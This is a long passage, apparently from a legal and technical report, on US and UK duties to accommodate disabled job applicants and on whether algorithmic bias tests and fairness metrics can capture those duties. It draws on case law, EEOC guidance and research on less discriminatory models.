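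The duty to accommodate applies to "known" limitations, so it generally begins when the applicant tells the employer about her limitation. According to the EEOC's 2002 guidance, she can do this in plain English, by any means of communication, and at any point in the application process. A relative or doctor can do it for her. She does not have to mention the ADA, but she must connect the change she wants with a medical condition. An employee who says he has trouble arriving on time because of medical treatment has made a request, but one who asks for a new chair because his is uncomfortable has not.

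The employer and the applicant should then work out what would help in an informal discussion that American lawyers call the interactive process. The applicant has to describe the barrier but doesn't have to know the solution. For example, she could write that her screen reader skips the answers to question 6, and the employer could ask whether text descriptions would be enough or she would prefer to take the test by telephone.

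If the disability or the need for accommodation is not obvious, the employer can ask for reasonable medical documentation. It can't normally demand the applicant's complete medical records, which are likely to contain much that is unrelated to the test. An applicant who refuses to provide reasonable documentation loses her entitlement to the accommodation. An employer that ignores her request for accommodation or refuses to discuss it risks liability for failing to accommodate.

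### *US Airways v. Barnett* and the burden of proof

The words "reasonable" and "undue hardship" overlap, and for some years it was unclear who had to prove what. The U.S. Supreme Court's *US Airways, Inc. v. Barnett* (2002) settled much of this. Barnett injured his back handling cargo and moved to a less demanding job in the airline's mailroom. The airline later opened that job to bidding under a seniority system. He asked to stay as an accommodation for his disability, but the airline refused and he lost his job.

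The airline argued that an accommodation could never be reasonable if it broke the seniority rules. Mr Barnett argued that "reasonable" meant only that the accommodation would meet his needs. The Court rejected both readings. The employee must show that an accommodation seems reasonable on its face, meaning in the ordinary run of cases. The employer must then show special circumstances, usually particular to the case, that make it an undue hardship. Justice O'Connor's concurrence endorses this division of the burden.

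An applicant who wants a test that works with her screen reader should have little trouble meeting her part of the burden of proof. To meet its part, the employer would need to prove facts about its own situation, such as that the supplier could not produce a compatible version before the vacancy closed and that nobody on staff was free to read out the questions.

Mr Barnett's own request was harder because it conflicted with a seniority system. The Court held that such a conflict is ordinarily enough to make an accommodation unreasonable, because seniority systems give employees an expectation of fair and uniform treatment. He could still win by showing special circumstances, for instance that the airline often changed the system or had already made so many exceptions that one more would not matter. The Court sent the case back so both sides could argue on that basis.

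A standard test has a weaker claim to this protection than a seniority system, even though both treat everyone alike. Employees build up seniority over years and plan around it, whereas other applicants lose little if one person answers the same questions by telephone. The Court also found no sign in the statute that Congress meant to undermine seniority systems, but the statute expressly mentions changing examinations.

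### Casey Martin's golf cart

The clearest American statement that the decision must consider the individual's circumstances is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *PGA Tour, Inc. v. Casey Martin* (2001). Mr Martin had a circulatory disorder that had wasted his right leg, and walking a full course put him at risk of a haemorrhage or a broken shin. The PGA Tour, which runs professional golf tournaments, banned carts in the final stage of its qualifying competition. Mr Martin sent detailed medical records with his request for a cart, but the Tour refused to review them.

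Mr Martin sued the PGA Tour under the ADA. The trial court found that he was an independent contractor, so he had no claim as an employee under Title I, but he could still sue under Title III, which covers businesses open to the public. Title III requires reasonable changes to a business's rules unless they would "fundamentally alter" what it offers. The Tour said that it required players to walk in order to tire them, and called Arnold Palmer and Jack Nicklaus to explain that fatigue can decide a tournament. Neither gave an opinion on whether a cart would give Mr Martin an advantage.

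In PGA Tour v. Martin, the trial judge accepted an expert's estimate that walking the course uses about 500 calories over five hours. He also found that Mr Martin still had to walk more than a mile in each round with a cart, and that coping with his disability tired him more than walking tired his competitors. The Supreme Court ruled for Mr Martin by seven votes to two. It reasoned that, even if fatigue affected results, exempting him from the walking rule did not defeat the rule's purpose because he was already more tired than his competitors.

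The same reasoning applies to the railway company's speed cut-off. The company may have sound evidence that applicants who answer quickly make better signallers, just as Palmer and Nicklaus may have been right about golfers in general. But that evidence does not show whether a man with a tremor who answers by voice decides quickly enough. The company has to let him answer by voice and time him to find out.

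In a similar golf case, another federal appeals court had thought it too burdensome for organisers to assess requests one by one. The Supreme Court accepted that the ADA imposes some administrative burden but thought Congress intended organisers to give individual attention to the handful of requests they might receive. An employer with 1,000 applicants and five requests has to assess five people individually, so the duty remains manageable even if the rest of the process is automated.

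Justice Scalia, dissenting, argued that the rules of any game are arbitrary, and that no court can declare one inessential if the organiser disagrees. This objection is serious in sport, where nothing outside the game shows what the rules ought to be, but it has much less force in hiring, because Title I requires an employer to show that a test which screens out disabled people relates to the job.

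### Weighing cost against benefit

Lori Vande Zande, who was paralysed from the waist down and used a wheelchair, did clerical and administrative work for the state of Wisconsin. She asked the state to set the sinks at 34 inches instead of 36 in a building under construction. She also asked it to restore 16.5 hours of sick leave. She had used the leave during eight weeks at home with pressure ulcers, for hours when she could not work because the state had refused to give her a computer. In *Vande Zande v. Wisconsin Department of Administration* (1995), Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected both requests.

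His opinion became influential because it made cost part of the meaning of "reasonable". The employee must show that the accommodation would work and that its cost is proportionate to its benefit. The employer can then show that, on closer examination, the cost is excessive compared with either the benefit or the employer's own financial health. The parties do not always have to quantify the costs and benefits, and an accommodation is not unreasonable just because it costs slightly more than it is worth.

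Sunstein (2007), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis without Analyzing Costs or Benefits*, accepted that this was a plausible reading of the statute but criticised how Judge Posner applied it. Lowering the sink on Ms Vande Zande's floor would have cost $150, and lowering all of them no more than about $2,000. Posner thought that access to the bathroom sink was enough and that employers need not spend even modest sums to make working conditions identical. He did not seriously try to value what she lost by having to wash her coffee cup in the bathroom while her colleagues used the kitchenette. Sunstein thought that avoiding such harms, including the stigma, was worth at least $150.

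Comparing an accommodation's cost with its benefit depends on how a court measures the benefit. Suppose a blind applicant asks to take a test by telephone, which would take an hour of a recruiter's time and cost $60. If she has a 5% chance of getting a job that pays $5,000 a year more than she earns now, the opportunity is worth $250 in the first year alone. But if she is short of money, she might be unable to pay even $60 for it. Sunstein makes the general point that people would sometimes pay far less for an accommodation than they would demand to give it up, and that the ADA does not seem designed to help only those who can pay.

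The EEOC opposed any weighing of costs against benefits. In a note to its guidance, it pointed out that the House of Representatives had defeated an amendment under which courts would have presumed undue hardship if an accommodation cost more than 10% of the employee's salary. For a worker earning $40,000, the threshold would have been $4,000, whether she worked for a corner shop or an oil company. Congress instead chose a list of factors for deciding whether a hardship is undue.

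By the time Sunstein wrote, lower courts had largely adopted something like Judge Posner's approach, so an applicant should expect an employer to argue about whether an accommodation's cost is proportionate to its benefit. For hiring tests, the choice between the two readings will often make little difference, because an alternative format is cheap and the applicant may lose a job without it. The choice matters more for a costly change, such as commissioning a new assessment for one person.

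### What the EEOC wrote about algorithms

In May 2022 the EEOC explained how these rules apply to screening software in *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022), a technical assistance document with questions and answers for employers and applicants. It carried a notice that its contents did not have the force of law and were not meant to bind the public. The agency presented it as an application of existing law, not a new policy.

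The EEOC has explained that a tool sold as "bias-free" can still screen out disabled people. A supplier who makes this claim usually means that it has compared average results between groups, such as men and women, and changed the tool to reduce any difference. Doing the same for disability would not make the tool safe, because each disability is unique. A disability can lower one person's score however well other disabled people do. The agency added in a note that employers generally have no way of knowing which of the people they test a tool on are disabled, so a supplier would struggle to make this comparison for disability.

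A valid test can give a false result. If an employer requires a score of 90% on a video game that measures memory, a blind applicant will fail because he cannot see the game, though he may have an excellent memory and be able to do the job. Researchers may have validated the game by showing that it measures memory accurately in most people, but that is not evidence that it does so in people who cannot see the screen. The EEOC gave a similar example of software that rates problem-solving from speech patterns in a video interview and gives a low score to an applicant with a speech impediment.

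Some employers use personality tests to find applicants who resemble their most successful staff. In the EEOC's example, an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder may score poorly on the ability to ignore distractions. Her score may be accurate, and it may correctly predict that she would struggle in the usual working conditions. But she would not have to work in those conditions if she were entitled to a quiet workstation or noise-cancelling headphones.

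Suppose the job requires 12 completed cases a day. The tool correctly predicts that she would complete 9 in an open-plan office without headphones, so it rejects her. With headphones, she would complete 13.

A test for equal error rates would miss this too. The tester would check the prediction against past employees' records. If people with the same condition had completed about 9 cases without accommodations, the rejection would count as correct. A better-trained model would predict the 9 more precisely, but the employer needs to know about the 13, which may not be in its data.

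The EEOC therefore advised employers to measure necessary abilities directly instead of inferring them from traits that successful employees share. An employer hiring someone to write reports should look at the applicant's writing, not at how closely her personality matches that of its current report writers. The EEOC also advised employers to tell people what a tool measures. A blind employee who dictates to her computer would have no reason to ask for an accommodation if she did not know that her productivity score depended on keystrokes per minute.

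Employers could not pass these duties to a supplier. If an applicant told the testing company that a medical condition was making the test difficult, and the company did nothing, the EEOC thought the employer would probably be liable, even if the employer never heard about the request. An applicant could also ask for reassessment after a poor score.

### The withdrawal and the text that remains

The EEOC took the document off its website in late January 2025, days after President Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw lists the document among the agency's withdrawals. It was technical assistance approved by the EEOC's Chair, not a regulation, so the agency could remove it without the public consultation usually required to repeal a regulation.

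Only Congress can repeal the statute, and the main points of the document rest on provisions that are still in force.

| What the EEOC wrote in 2022 | Provision that remains in Title 42 |
|---|---|
| A tool can unlawfully exclude one disabled person, however well others do | Section 12112(b)(6), which protects "an individual with a disability" as well as a class |
| An employer must offer an accessible or alternative test unless that causes undue hardship | Sections 12111(9) and 12112(b)(5) |
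| A memory game must not measure sight | Section 12112(b)(7), on accurate tests |
| An applicant who could do the job with headphones may have a claim | Section 12113(a), under which the defence fails if an accommodation would have been enough |
| Software must not seek medical information before an offer | Section 12112(d) |
| An employer may be responsible for its supplier | Section 12112(b)(2), on contracts, and section 12111(5), on agents |

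The withdrawal still weakens claimants' position. Judges do not have to follow the EEOC's view, but they may find it persuasive. In March 2026, a federal judge gave weight to the agency's longstanding view that the age discrimination statute protects job applicants (HR Dive, 2026). A lawyer who cites the 2022 document will have to admit that the EEOC has withdrawn it. The withdrawal probably matters least for the blind applicant and the memory game, which the accuracy rule covers almost word for word. It matters more for the distraction test, because the statute does not mention predictions about working conditions, and a judge would have to reach the same result from the wording of the defence.

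### Claims against Workday, Criteria and Meta

American courts have not yet decided how these provisions apply to modern screening tools. Three current disputes may help settle the question, but the claims in all three are still allegations.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, job applicants are suing Workday, whose recruitment software many large employers use. The first named plaintiff says he was rejected for more than 100 positions at such employers. Another plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, brought the disability claim discussed here. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that claim on 6 March 2026 because the complaint contained no facts about how the software discriminated against disabled people, but she let the plaintiffs revise it. They then alleged that Workday's tools use employment gaps, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, which often accompany conditions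 such as cancer.

According to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, on 22 June the judge let that version proceed, with its claim that the software can weed out applicants through "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as employment gaps. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge considers whether the facts alleged would break the law if they were true. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the tools use such information and that the applicant lost an opportunity because of it.

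Workday calls the claims false and says that its technology considers only job qualifications, does not make hiring decisions, and is not trained to use or identify traits such as disability. That would be a good answer to an accusation of deliberate discrimination, but it is a weaker answer to the screen-out rule, since a tool can exclude a cancer survivor for a gap in her CV without any information about cancer. The EEOC's 2022 document described a nearly identical case, a chatbot that rejects anyone with a significant employment gap, including someone who had stopped work for treatment. If the plaintiffs prove the facts, the argument should turn to whether the jobs require continuous employment.

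On 6 October, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring assessments. Their complaint focuses on Emotify, an emotional intelligence test in which applicants interpret facial expressions and match them to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism and so may exclude qualified autistic people.

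It also argues that giving such a test before a job offer probably amounts to a disability inquiry or a medical examination, which both California law and the ADA prohibit at that stage. An employer that breaks the ban on early medical examinations can be liable even if every autistic applicant passes, and even to an applicant who is not disabled. However, the test could resemble a clinical one without revealing a diagnosis, so the department would have to examine what the scores disclose. The screen-out argument depends more on the job. Reading faces may be essential for a crisis counsellor, but an employer would struggle to explain why a warehouse clerk needs to do it.

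The third dispute concerns people who already had jobs. *Meta Faces Landmark Lawsuit Alleging AI Tools Targeted Disabled Workers for Layoffs* (Curl, 2026) reported in July on a lawsuit over Meta's use of AI tools to choose whom to dismiss. The plaintiffs argue that employees on protected leave received lower scores because the systems had less activity to measure. If so, the tools treated absence as poor performance. The ADA covers dismissal as well as hiring, and leave for treatment can itself be an accommodation. But people also take protected leave for other reasons, such as the birth of a child, so a plaintiff with an ADA claim would need to connect the low score with a disability.

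Comparing the average scores of disabled and non-disabled employees might not reveal such a fault, because most disabled employees are not on leave at any one time. A more direct check would be to see what score the system gives a month with no activity.

### The British and American duties compared

British and American employers often owe a disabled applicant the same practical help, but the two countries' statutes differ on when the duty begins, what each side must prove and when the employer can refuse.

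| | Equality Act 2010 | ADA, Title I |
|---|---|---|
| Private employers covered | Any size | 15 or more employees |
| What starts the duty | The employer knows, or should know, of the disability and the disadvantage | The employer knows of the limitation, usually because the person asks |
| What the disabled person shows | A substantial disadvantage and the broad nature of an adjustment | An accommodation that seems reasonable in the ordinary run of cases |
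| When the employer can refuse | The step would not be reasonable | The accommodation is unreasonable or would cause undue hardship |
| Conflict with rules that protect other staff | The employer may have to waive a competitive interview (*Archibald*) | A seniority system normally prevails (*Barnett*) |
| Questions about disability before an offer | Allowed for certain purposes, including adjustments and diversity monitoring | Generally banned, but the employer may ask whether applicants need an accommodation for the hiring process |
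| Defence of a test that excludes a disabled person | Proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim | Job-related, consistent with business necessity, and no accommodation would be enough |

The difference over notice would affect the five screen-reader users. One of them wrote on his application that he was blind but did not ask for an accommodation. A British employer probably had to ask how he would take the test. An American employer could more easily argue that he should have reported the problem, although he could still bring a screen-out claim, and the accuracy rule might also help him. For the applicant who asked two weeks in advance, the result should be the same in both countries.

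Mr Mallon, who wanted to apply to AECOM by telephone because of his dyspraxia, would have a mixed case in the United States. Under the EEOC's 2002 guidance, an employer cannot ignore a request because it came in the wrong form, and his email linked the change he wanted to his condition. But an applicant should also describe the barrier, and he never explained that he could not create an account, even though AECOM wrote back several times to ask. An American court might decide that he, rather than AECOM, was responsible for the failed discussion.

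The American limit on accommodation looks stricter for employers than the British one, because it is harder to prove "significant difficulty or expense" than to prove that a step was not reasonable. Judge Posner's reading narrows the difference by counting cost when deciding whether an accommodation is "reasonable", before the employer has to prove hardship. British tribunals also consider cost and the employer's resources, but in a single decision about whether the employer should have taken the step.

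A British employer has more to justify than an American one when a test screens out a disabled applicant. Suppose a blind man applies for a job inspecting printed fabric for faults, and no equipment or change in duties would enable him to see them. An American employer that proves this has a complete defence to the screen-out claim. A British tribunal would reach the same result, but only after weighing the employer's need against the harm to the applicant. That weighing could matter if the test measured a useful but minor skill and the applicant lost a job he could otherwise do. An American court would decide the same case by asking whether the skill was really an essential function or a business necessity.

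## Whether the two duties can be written as a test

A bias test that uses only a tool's outputs and people's group labels cannot always match a tribunal's ruling on whether an employer acted lawfully, even though both have two possible outcomes. Two employers can have exactly the same results by group when only one of them has broken the law.

### Two employers with the same results

Suppose two insurers, Harbour and Meadow, use the same online test to recruit claims assessors, who do all their work in writing. Each has 500 applicants, and the two sets of results are identical.

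| | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Not disabled | 450 | 90 | 20% |

The impact ratio is 1.0 at both companies, so both meet any threshold. At each company, one of the disabled applicants is a deaf woman who cannot follow the recorded conversations in the test. Two weeks beforehand, she asks for a transcript. Harbour sends an accurate one, and its applicant uses it but scores 58, below the cut-off of 60. Meadow never replies, so its applicant guesses the answers to the questions about the recordings and also scores 58.

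Harbour has met its duty. Meadow has failed to make a reasonable adjustment under the Equality Act, and under the ADA it would have to show that sending a transcript was an undue hardship. Yet a file of every applicant's score, result and group would be identical for both companies. A bias test always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so it must either pass both companies or fail both, and either way it is wrong about one of them. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 or using a more sophisticated formula does not help.

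Comparing error rates does not help either. If the tester also knows who could do the job, and neither woman could, both rejections count as correct. But Meadow is still liable in Britain, because after *Brookes* a disabled applicant does not have to prove that she would have passed with the adjustment.

The same point applies to proportionality. The numbers of men and women who passed were the same in the railway company's cases A and B, but only in B had the company found cut-offs that did nearly as well with less harm.

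The argument is limited, because a test could tell Harbour from Meadow if the file also recorded whether the company answered requests. Whether a richer test could match the law depends on why the results fall short.

### What the results leave out

Some of the relevant facts are missing from the file, such as what the employer needed, which other methods it tried and what a transcript would have cost. Someone could add them.

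Other facts concern one person, while selection rates describe groups. Small samples make this problem worse, as with the five screen-reader users, but large samples would not solve it. Even if 1,000 deaf applicants took the test and passed as often as everyone else, the tester would not know whether this woman needed a transcript, because some of the others may have had enough hearing to follow the recordings.

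The duties also concern conduct over time. Harbour and Meadow used the same software, so nobody could tell them apart by examining it. They differed in what their staff did during two weeks, and an auditor who approved the tool in January could not have known about a request in March. In Britain, compliance depends on the result of that conduct, not the employer's reasoning. Binns and Kirkham note that an organisation can even comply with the duty to make adjustments by accident.

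Finally, even with all the facts available, someone has to judge what counts as "reasonable", "proportionate" or a "particular disadvantage". In *Seymour-Smith*, as Weerts and colleagues recall, the European Court of Justice thought the statistics did not appear to show a considerable gap between women and men, but a majority of the House of Lords later decided that the gap needed justification. In another European case, *YS v NK*, a cut to large pensions affected mainly men. The Advocate General, who advises the court, did not see this as a sign of discrimination because it merely reflected men's higher earnings. Her reasoning would not have applied to a gap of the same size that worsened women's existing disadvantage.

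Adding columns to the file supplies missing facts and, if employers keep good records, information about conduct. It helps much less with identifying the individual's needs, which may be unknown until someone asks her, and it does not settle what the open words mean.

### Contextual equality

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell base their argument against automation on the law's open-ended wording. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* reviews EU case law and finds that judges decide case by case who belongs to the disadvantaged group, whom to compare it with, how serious the harm is and what evidence counts, which they call contextual equality. EU law sets no statistical threshold because the size of disparity that matters depends on the kind of harm, whether it falls on a minority and the country's history of inequality.

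The paper regards this flexibility as intentional and useful. It also argues that a developer who replaces it with a metric and a threshold built into a system is answering a political question that belongs to courts and legislators, and that the answer stays in the code after circumstances change.

An analysis of two tests found in European judgments shows how much the choice of test can matter. Let *D* be the protected group's share of the people who lose out, and *A* its share of the people who benefit.

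- Demographic disparity exists if *D* > *A*.
- Negative dominance exists if *D* > 50% > *A*.

If a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees makes a decision that harms all 10 Black employees and 10 of the white ones, *D* is 10 out of 20, or 50%, and *A* is zero. The first test detects a disparity, but the second does not because *D* is not above 50%, even though the decision harmed every Black employee and only a tenth of the white ones. Courts adopted the second test in early sex discrimination cases, where each group was about half the population and the two tests gave the same answer. If a developer copied it into a hiring tool, smaller minorities would get less protection.

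The paper acknowledges that flexibility can let would-be discriminators choose whichever metric suits them, and that judges have relied on intuition, which is a poor guide to patterns inside software. It proposes standardising the evidence and leaving the verdict to the judge.

### Conditional demographic disparity

The statistic they recommend, conditional demographic disparity, calculates the same two shares among people with the same relevant attribute *R*. *D*<sub>R</sub> is the protected group's share of the people with *R* who lose out, and *A*<sub>R</sub> is its share of those who benefit. A disparity exists if *D*<sub>R</sub> > *A*<sub>R</sub>.

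The example is a study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the six departments for which figures are given, the university admitted 44% of male and 30% of female applicants, an impact ratio of 0.68. Here *R* is the department. Department A rejected 332 people, 19 of them women, so *D*<sub>R</sub> is 5.7%. It admitted 601 people, 89 of them women, so *A*<sub>R</sub> is 14.8%. If *D*<sub>R</sub> minus *A*<sub>R</sub> is positive, women did worse.

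| Department | Women among the rejected | Women among the admitted | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7% | 14.8% | −9.1 |
| B | 3.7% | 5.2% | −1.4 |
| C | 65.6% | 62.7% | +2.9 |
| D | 46.7% | 48.7% | −2.0 |
| E | 68.4% | 63.9% | +4.5 |
| F | 47.5% | 52.2% | −4.7 |
| All six together | 46.1% | 32.5% | +13.6 |
| Average of the six, weighted by applicants | 39.8% | 41.8% | −2.0 |

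The combined figures suggest a large bias against women, but comparisons within departments show a small difference in their favour. The results differ because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

Somebody has to decide whether department is a fair attribute to hold constant. If a university gave fewer places to some subjects because women chose them, comparing applicants within departments would hide the discrimination. Similarly, if the company that rejected office administrators for gaps in employment compared only applicants without gaps, the disparity caused by its rule might vanish. The paper leaves the choice of *R* to the courts. It also warns that testing every possible attribute will turn up some disparities by chance, and that the statistic measures the size of a disparity without showing whether it is illegal or justified.

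Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, tried the statistic and an algorithm that reduces bias during training on three standard datasets. The algorithm's performance varied across datasets, and they concluded that legal fairness depends on the case and its justification.

Conditional demographic disparity measures disadvantage better than the impact ratio does, because it separates gaps within comparable groups from gaps between them. But it would not distinguish Harbour from Meadow, which have the same figures for any *R* in the file.

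### What a metric takes for granted

Weerts and colleagues describe the law as open-textured and changing, and reject the idea that it is a decision tree of fixed rules and exceptions. They see discrimination law as serving several purposes, including distributing opportunities and correcting historical injustice. They argue that no single metric or threshold can represent legal compliance, because each metric rests on its own assumption about which differences between people may be taken into account.

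A test for equal error rates, for example, assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. Amazon developed a recruitment tool that penalised CVs mentioning a women's chess team, although the company says it never used the tool. Weerts and colleagues point out that the tool was not necessarily less accurate for women. It had learned from past hiring, which had favoured men, so a tester who treated those past decisions as correct might have found little wrong.

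Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, classify fairness metrics as "bias preserving" or "bias transforming" according to how they treat existing inequality. They argue that an organisation that chooses a bias-preserving metric may take on extra obligations, because its decisions can put a group at a disadvantage that it then has to justify. An employer could therefore have to justify the effects of a tool that passed its bias test.

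In philosophy, this problem is about what to measure. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, divides any principle of fair distribution into a measure (what people receive) and a rule (how to share it out). In equal predictive accuracy, for instance, the measure is accuracy and the rule is equality. Researchers argue a good deal about which metric to adopt but often don't separate the measure from the rule, so they may overlook a bad choice of measure.

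Lundgard compares two ways of measuring justice. The philosopher John Rawls measured it by people's resources, such as income, opportunities and rights. Amartya Sen objected that people with the same resources can differ greatly in what they are able to do with them, and proposed measuring their capabilities instead. An employer that gives all 500 applicants the same recording and the same 30 minutes has distributed resources equally, but a deaf applicant cannot use the recording. The duty to make adjustments is much closer to Sen's view, because it starts from what the applicant can do.

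A capability is harder to measure than a selection rate. Lundgard lists public legibility and verifiability among the criteria for a measure of justice, and anyone can verify that 10 of 50 people passed. Finding out whether a person could use a test usually requires asking them. Lundgard proposes applying the capability approach through a participatory and democratic process, which would be demanding for a company filling one vacancy.

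### The case for a fixed threshold

The problem with bias tests cannot be that they give a yes-or-no result, because tribunals also reduce all the circumstances to a yes-or-no verdict. The case of Harbour and Meadow does not depend on objecting to such results. The tribunal can tell the two companies apart because it hears about the request and the silence that followed.

The argument also does not rule out software that receives the same evidence as the tribunal. A language model could process the emails, the trial data and the job description and output a judgment on whether Meadow acted reasonably. It would be assessing the whole case, which is a different task from running a bias test. The objection in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* about who is entitled to decide would still apply.

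A better argument for thresholds starts from the difference between rules and standards. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, because drivers know in advance what it forbids, whereas a duty to drive carefully is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what it required. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) treats the ban on indirect discrimination as closer to a standard, and accepts that it is therefore not always clear whether a practice breaks the ban.

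A fixed ratio would have advantages. An employer without a lawyer could check its own figures in minutes. A regulator could check thousands of employers without waiting for complaints, which matters because few rejected applicants sue. A claimant would know whether she had a case before spending money on it. Rules also leave less room for a judge's own attitudes. Binns and Kirkham report that British courts and tribunals have often failed to make reasonable adjustments themselves. They cite *Galo v Bombardier Aerospace* (2016), in which Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal found that a tribunal had made no appropriate arrangements for disabled litigants.

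Regulators could keep most of these advantages by using a threshold only to decide which employers must justify their tools, which is roughly what American agencies did with the four-fifths rule. An employer below the threshold would have to produce its evidence, and one above it would not be immune from claims. The employer in case A could then defend its test, and the employer in case C could still face a claim.

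Thresholds are easier to evade than their supporters suggest. In case A, the company passed 1,000 men and 700 women. It could reach a ratio of 0.8 by rejecting 125 of those men, since 700 is 80% of 875, without making any woman better off. Weerts and colleagues report that some bias-reducing algorithms achieve equality in this way, by taking benefits from the better-off group. They contrast this with *Cresco*, a case about religious holidays in which the European Court of Justice ruled that an employer had to extend a benefit to everyone and could not withdraw it instead. Hiring differs because places are usually limited, but rejecting 125 suitable men to improve a ratio would still help nobody.

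A threshold on results would seldom work for disability, because employers do not know which applicants belong to which group and the groups are small. But rules can also govern conduct, and disability law already has several that leave little to judgement. American employers may not ask about disability before making an offer, and British employers may not charge an applicant for an adjustment. A legislature could add a deadline for answering requests, which Meadow would have missed. Such a rule would be easy to check and hard to evade, and it would protect even a lone deaf applicant. It would not settle whether the employer's answer was reasonable.

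### Searching for less discriminatory models

Computers can help most in working out whether a less harmful method would be enough. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), the claimant in an American disparate-impact case has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

Such alternatives often exist because training a model involves chance. Retraining with a different random starting point can produce a model that is just as accurate overall but passes different people, and the gap between groups may be smaller. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports an argument by Black and colleagues that multiplicity undermines the business necessity defence. If many equally accurate models exist, no particular one is necessary, so the employer should look for a fairer one before choosing.

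Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that, when more people in one group are suitable, accuracy and equal selection rates conflict only for tools that are already extremely accurate. Suppose that 250 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women are suitable. A perfect tool would pass exactly those people, at rates of 50% and 40%. A tool that also passed 50 unsuitable women would equalise the rates but make 50 mistakes. A realistic tool that misjudges one applicant in ten makes 100 mistakes, so equal rates are mathematically possible with fewer mistakes than it already makes. This refutes any claim by employers that the gap is mathematically unavoidable, but it does not give them a usable tool, since nobody knows in advance who is suitable and choosing the 50 by sex would be unlawful.

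Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. But they also show that, given full information about the applicants, a firm can efficiently get as close to the best answer as it likes. In an experiment on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records, they retrained one kind of model up to 100 times and kept the version with the smallest disparity. On average, the more models they trained, the smaller the disparity was on new data, with no loss of performance.

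*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats how long an employer should keep searching as a stopping problem. Let *c* be the cost of training one more model and *b* the value of reducing the disparity by one unit. The employer may stop when the expected reduction from the next model is no more than *c*/*b*. The employer cannot observe that expected reduction, so the paper's algorithm calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability, which the employer can show to a court. On the paper's credit and housing data, the gain had fallen to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases fewer than ten were enough.

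The calculation depends on *b*, which the firm chooses. Suppose one more model costs $100 and should narrow the gap by 0.01 percentage points. An employer that values a percentage point at $5,000 would stop, because the model would have to narrow the gap by at least 100 ÷ 5,000, or 0.02 points, to be worth $100. An employer that values it at $50,000 would continue, because it needs only 0.002 points.

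| Value placed on one percentage point | Limit (*c*/*b*) | Expected gain from the next model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.02 points | 0.01 points | Stop |
| $50,000 | 0.002 points | 0.01 points | Continue |

Hays and colleagues find no consistent figure in American law for the extra cost a firm must accept to adopt an alternative. In 2020 the US housing department said that firms need not incur "materially greater costs" to do so. In 2023 it wrote that an alternative would not fail "simply because there will be some amount of increased cost". So a firm can prove that, by its own valuation, it searched long enough, but a court still has to decide whether that valuation was fair.

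Laufer and colleagues found a similar gap in the definition of an alternative. Suppose a claimant has the employer's old data, which record who was suitable, and its list of recent applicants. She proposes a rule that passes everyone who was suitable in the old data and everyone on the recent list. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first set and has no disparity on the second, but it is useless for hiring. Ordinary models can also fit past data perfectly and fail on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no purely quantitative definition will work, and that courts must ask whether a proposed model can reasonably be expected to perform as well in future.

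Access to data is another limit. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* notes that simple ways to find an alternative require the trained model or much of its training data, and a rejected applicant has neither. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) calls for faster searches and for theory that predicts when a fairer model is likely to exist.

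These searches also keep the employer's data and prediction target fixed. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) advises comparing an algorithm with what would happen without one, and questions whether inferring a candidate's motivation is a legitimate aim. Retraining a motivation-scoring model 100 times would not settle whether the aim is legitimate. In Britain, a slightly less effective alternative can count, so a search restricted to equally accurate models would miss some relevant alternatives.

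For disability, the developer usually cannot start the search because it has no labels from which to calculate a disparity. Where labels exist, a model that passes more disabled people on average may still be unusable for an applicant who needs a transcript.

### UK law as a decision problem

Sargeant and Magnusson go furthest in expressing British law mathematically. They start from decision theory, in which a decision-maker chooses the action with the highest expected value. Suppose an employer gains 10 by interviewing a suitable applicant and loses 5 by interviewing an unsuitable one. If *p* is the probability that an applicant is suitable, the expected value of interviewing her is 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above one third. The cut-off then follows from the employer's aims and the model's estimate of *p*.

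They attach the legal questions to the parts of this calculation. The prediction target has to represent a legitimate aim, and the inputs have to be legitimate for predicting it. They also distinguish real differences between people from errors in the model. The estimation error for an applicant is the model's probability minus the true one. Their standard, conditional estimation parity, requires the average error to be the same across protected groups among people with the same legitimate characteristics:

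E[error | protected group, legitimate characteristics] = E[error | legitimate characteristics]

A model could give a man a 60% chance of doing a job well and a woman a 50% chance when the two groups they represent have the same legitimate characteristics.

| | Estimate for him | True figure for him | Estimate for her | True figure for her | Error for him | Error for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
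| The model is wrong about women | 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 0 | −10 points |
| The model is right | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

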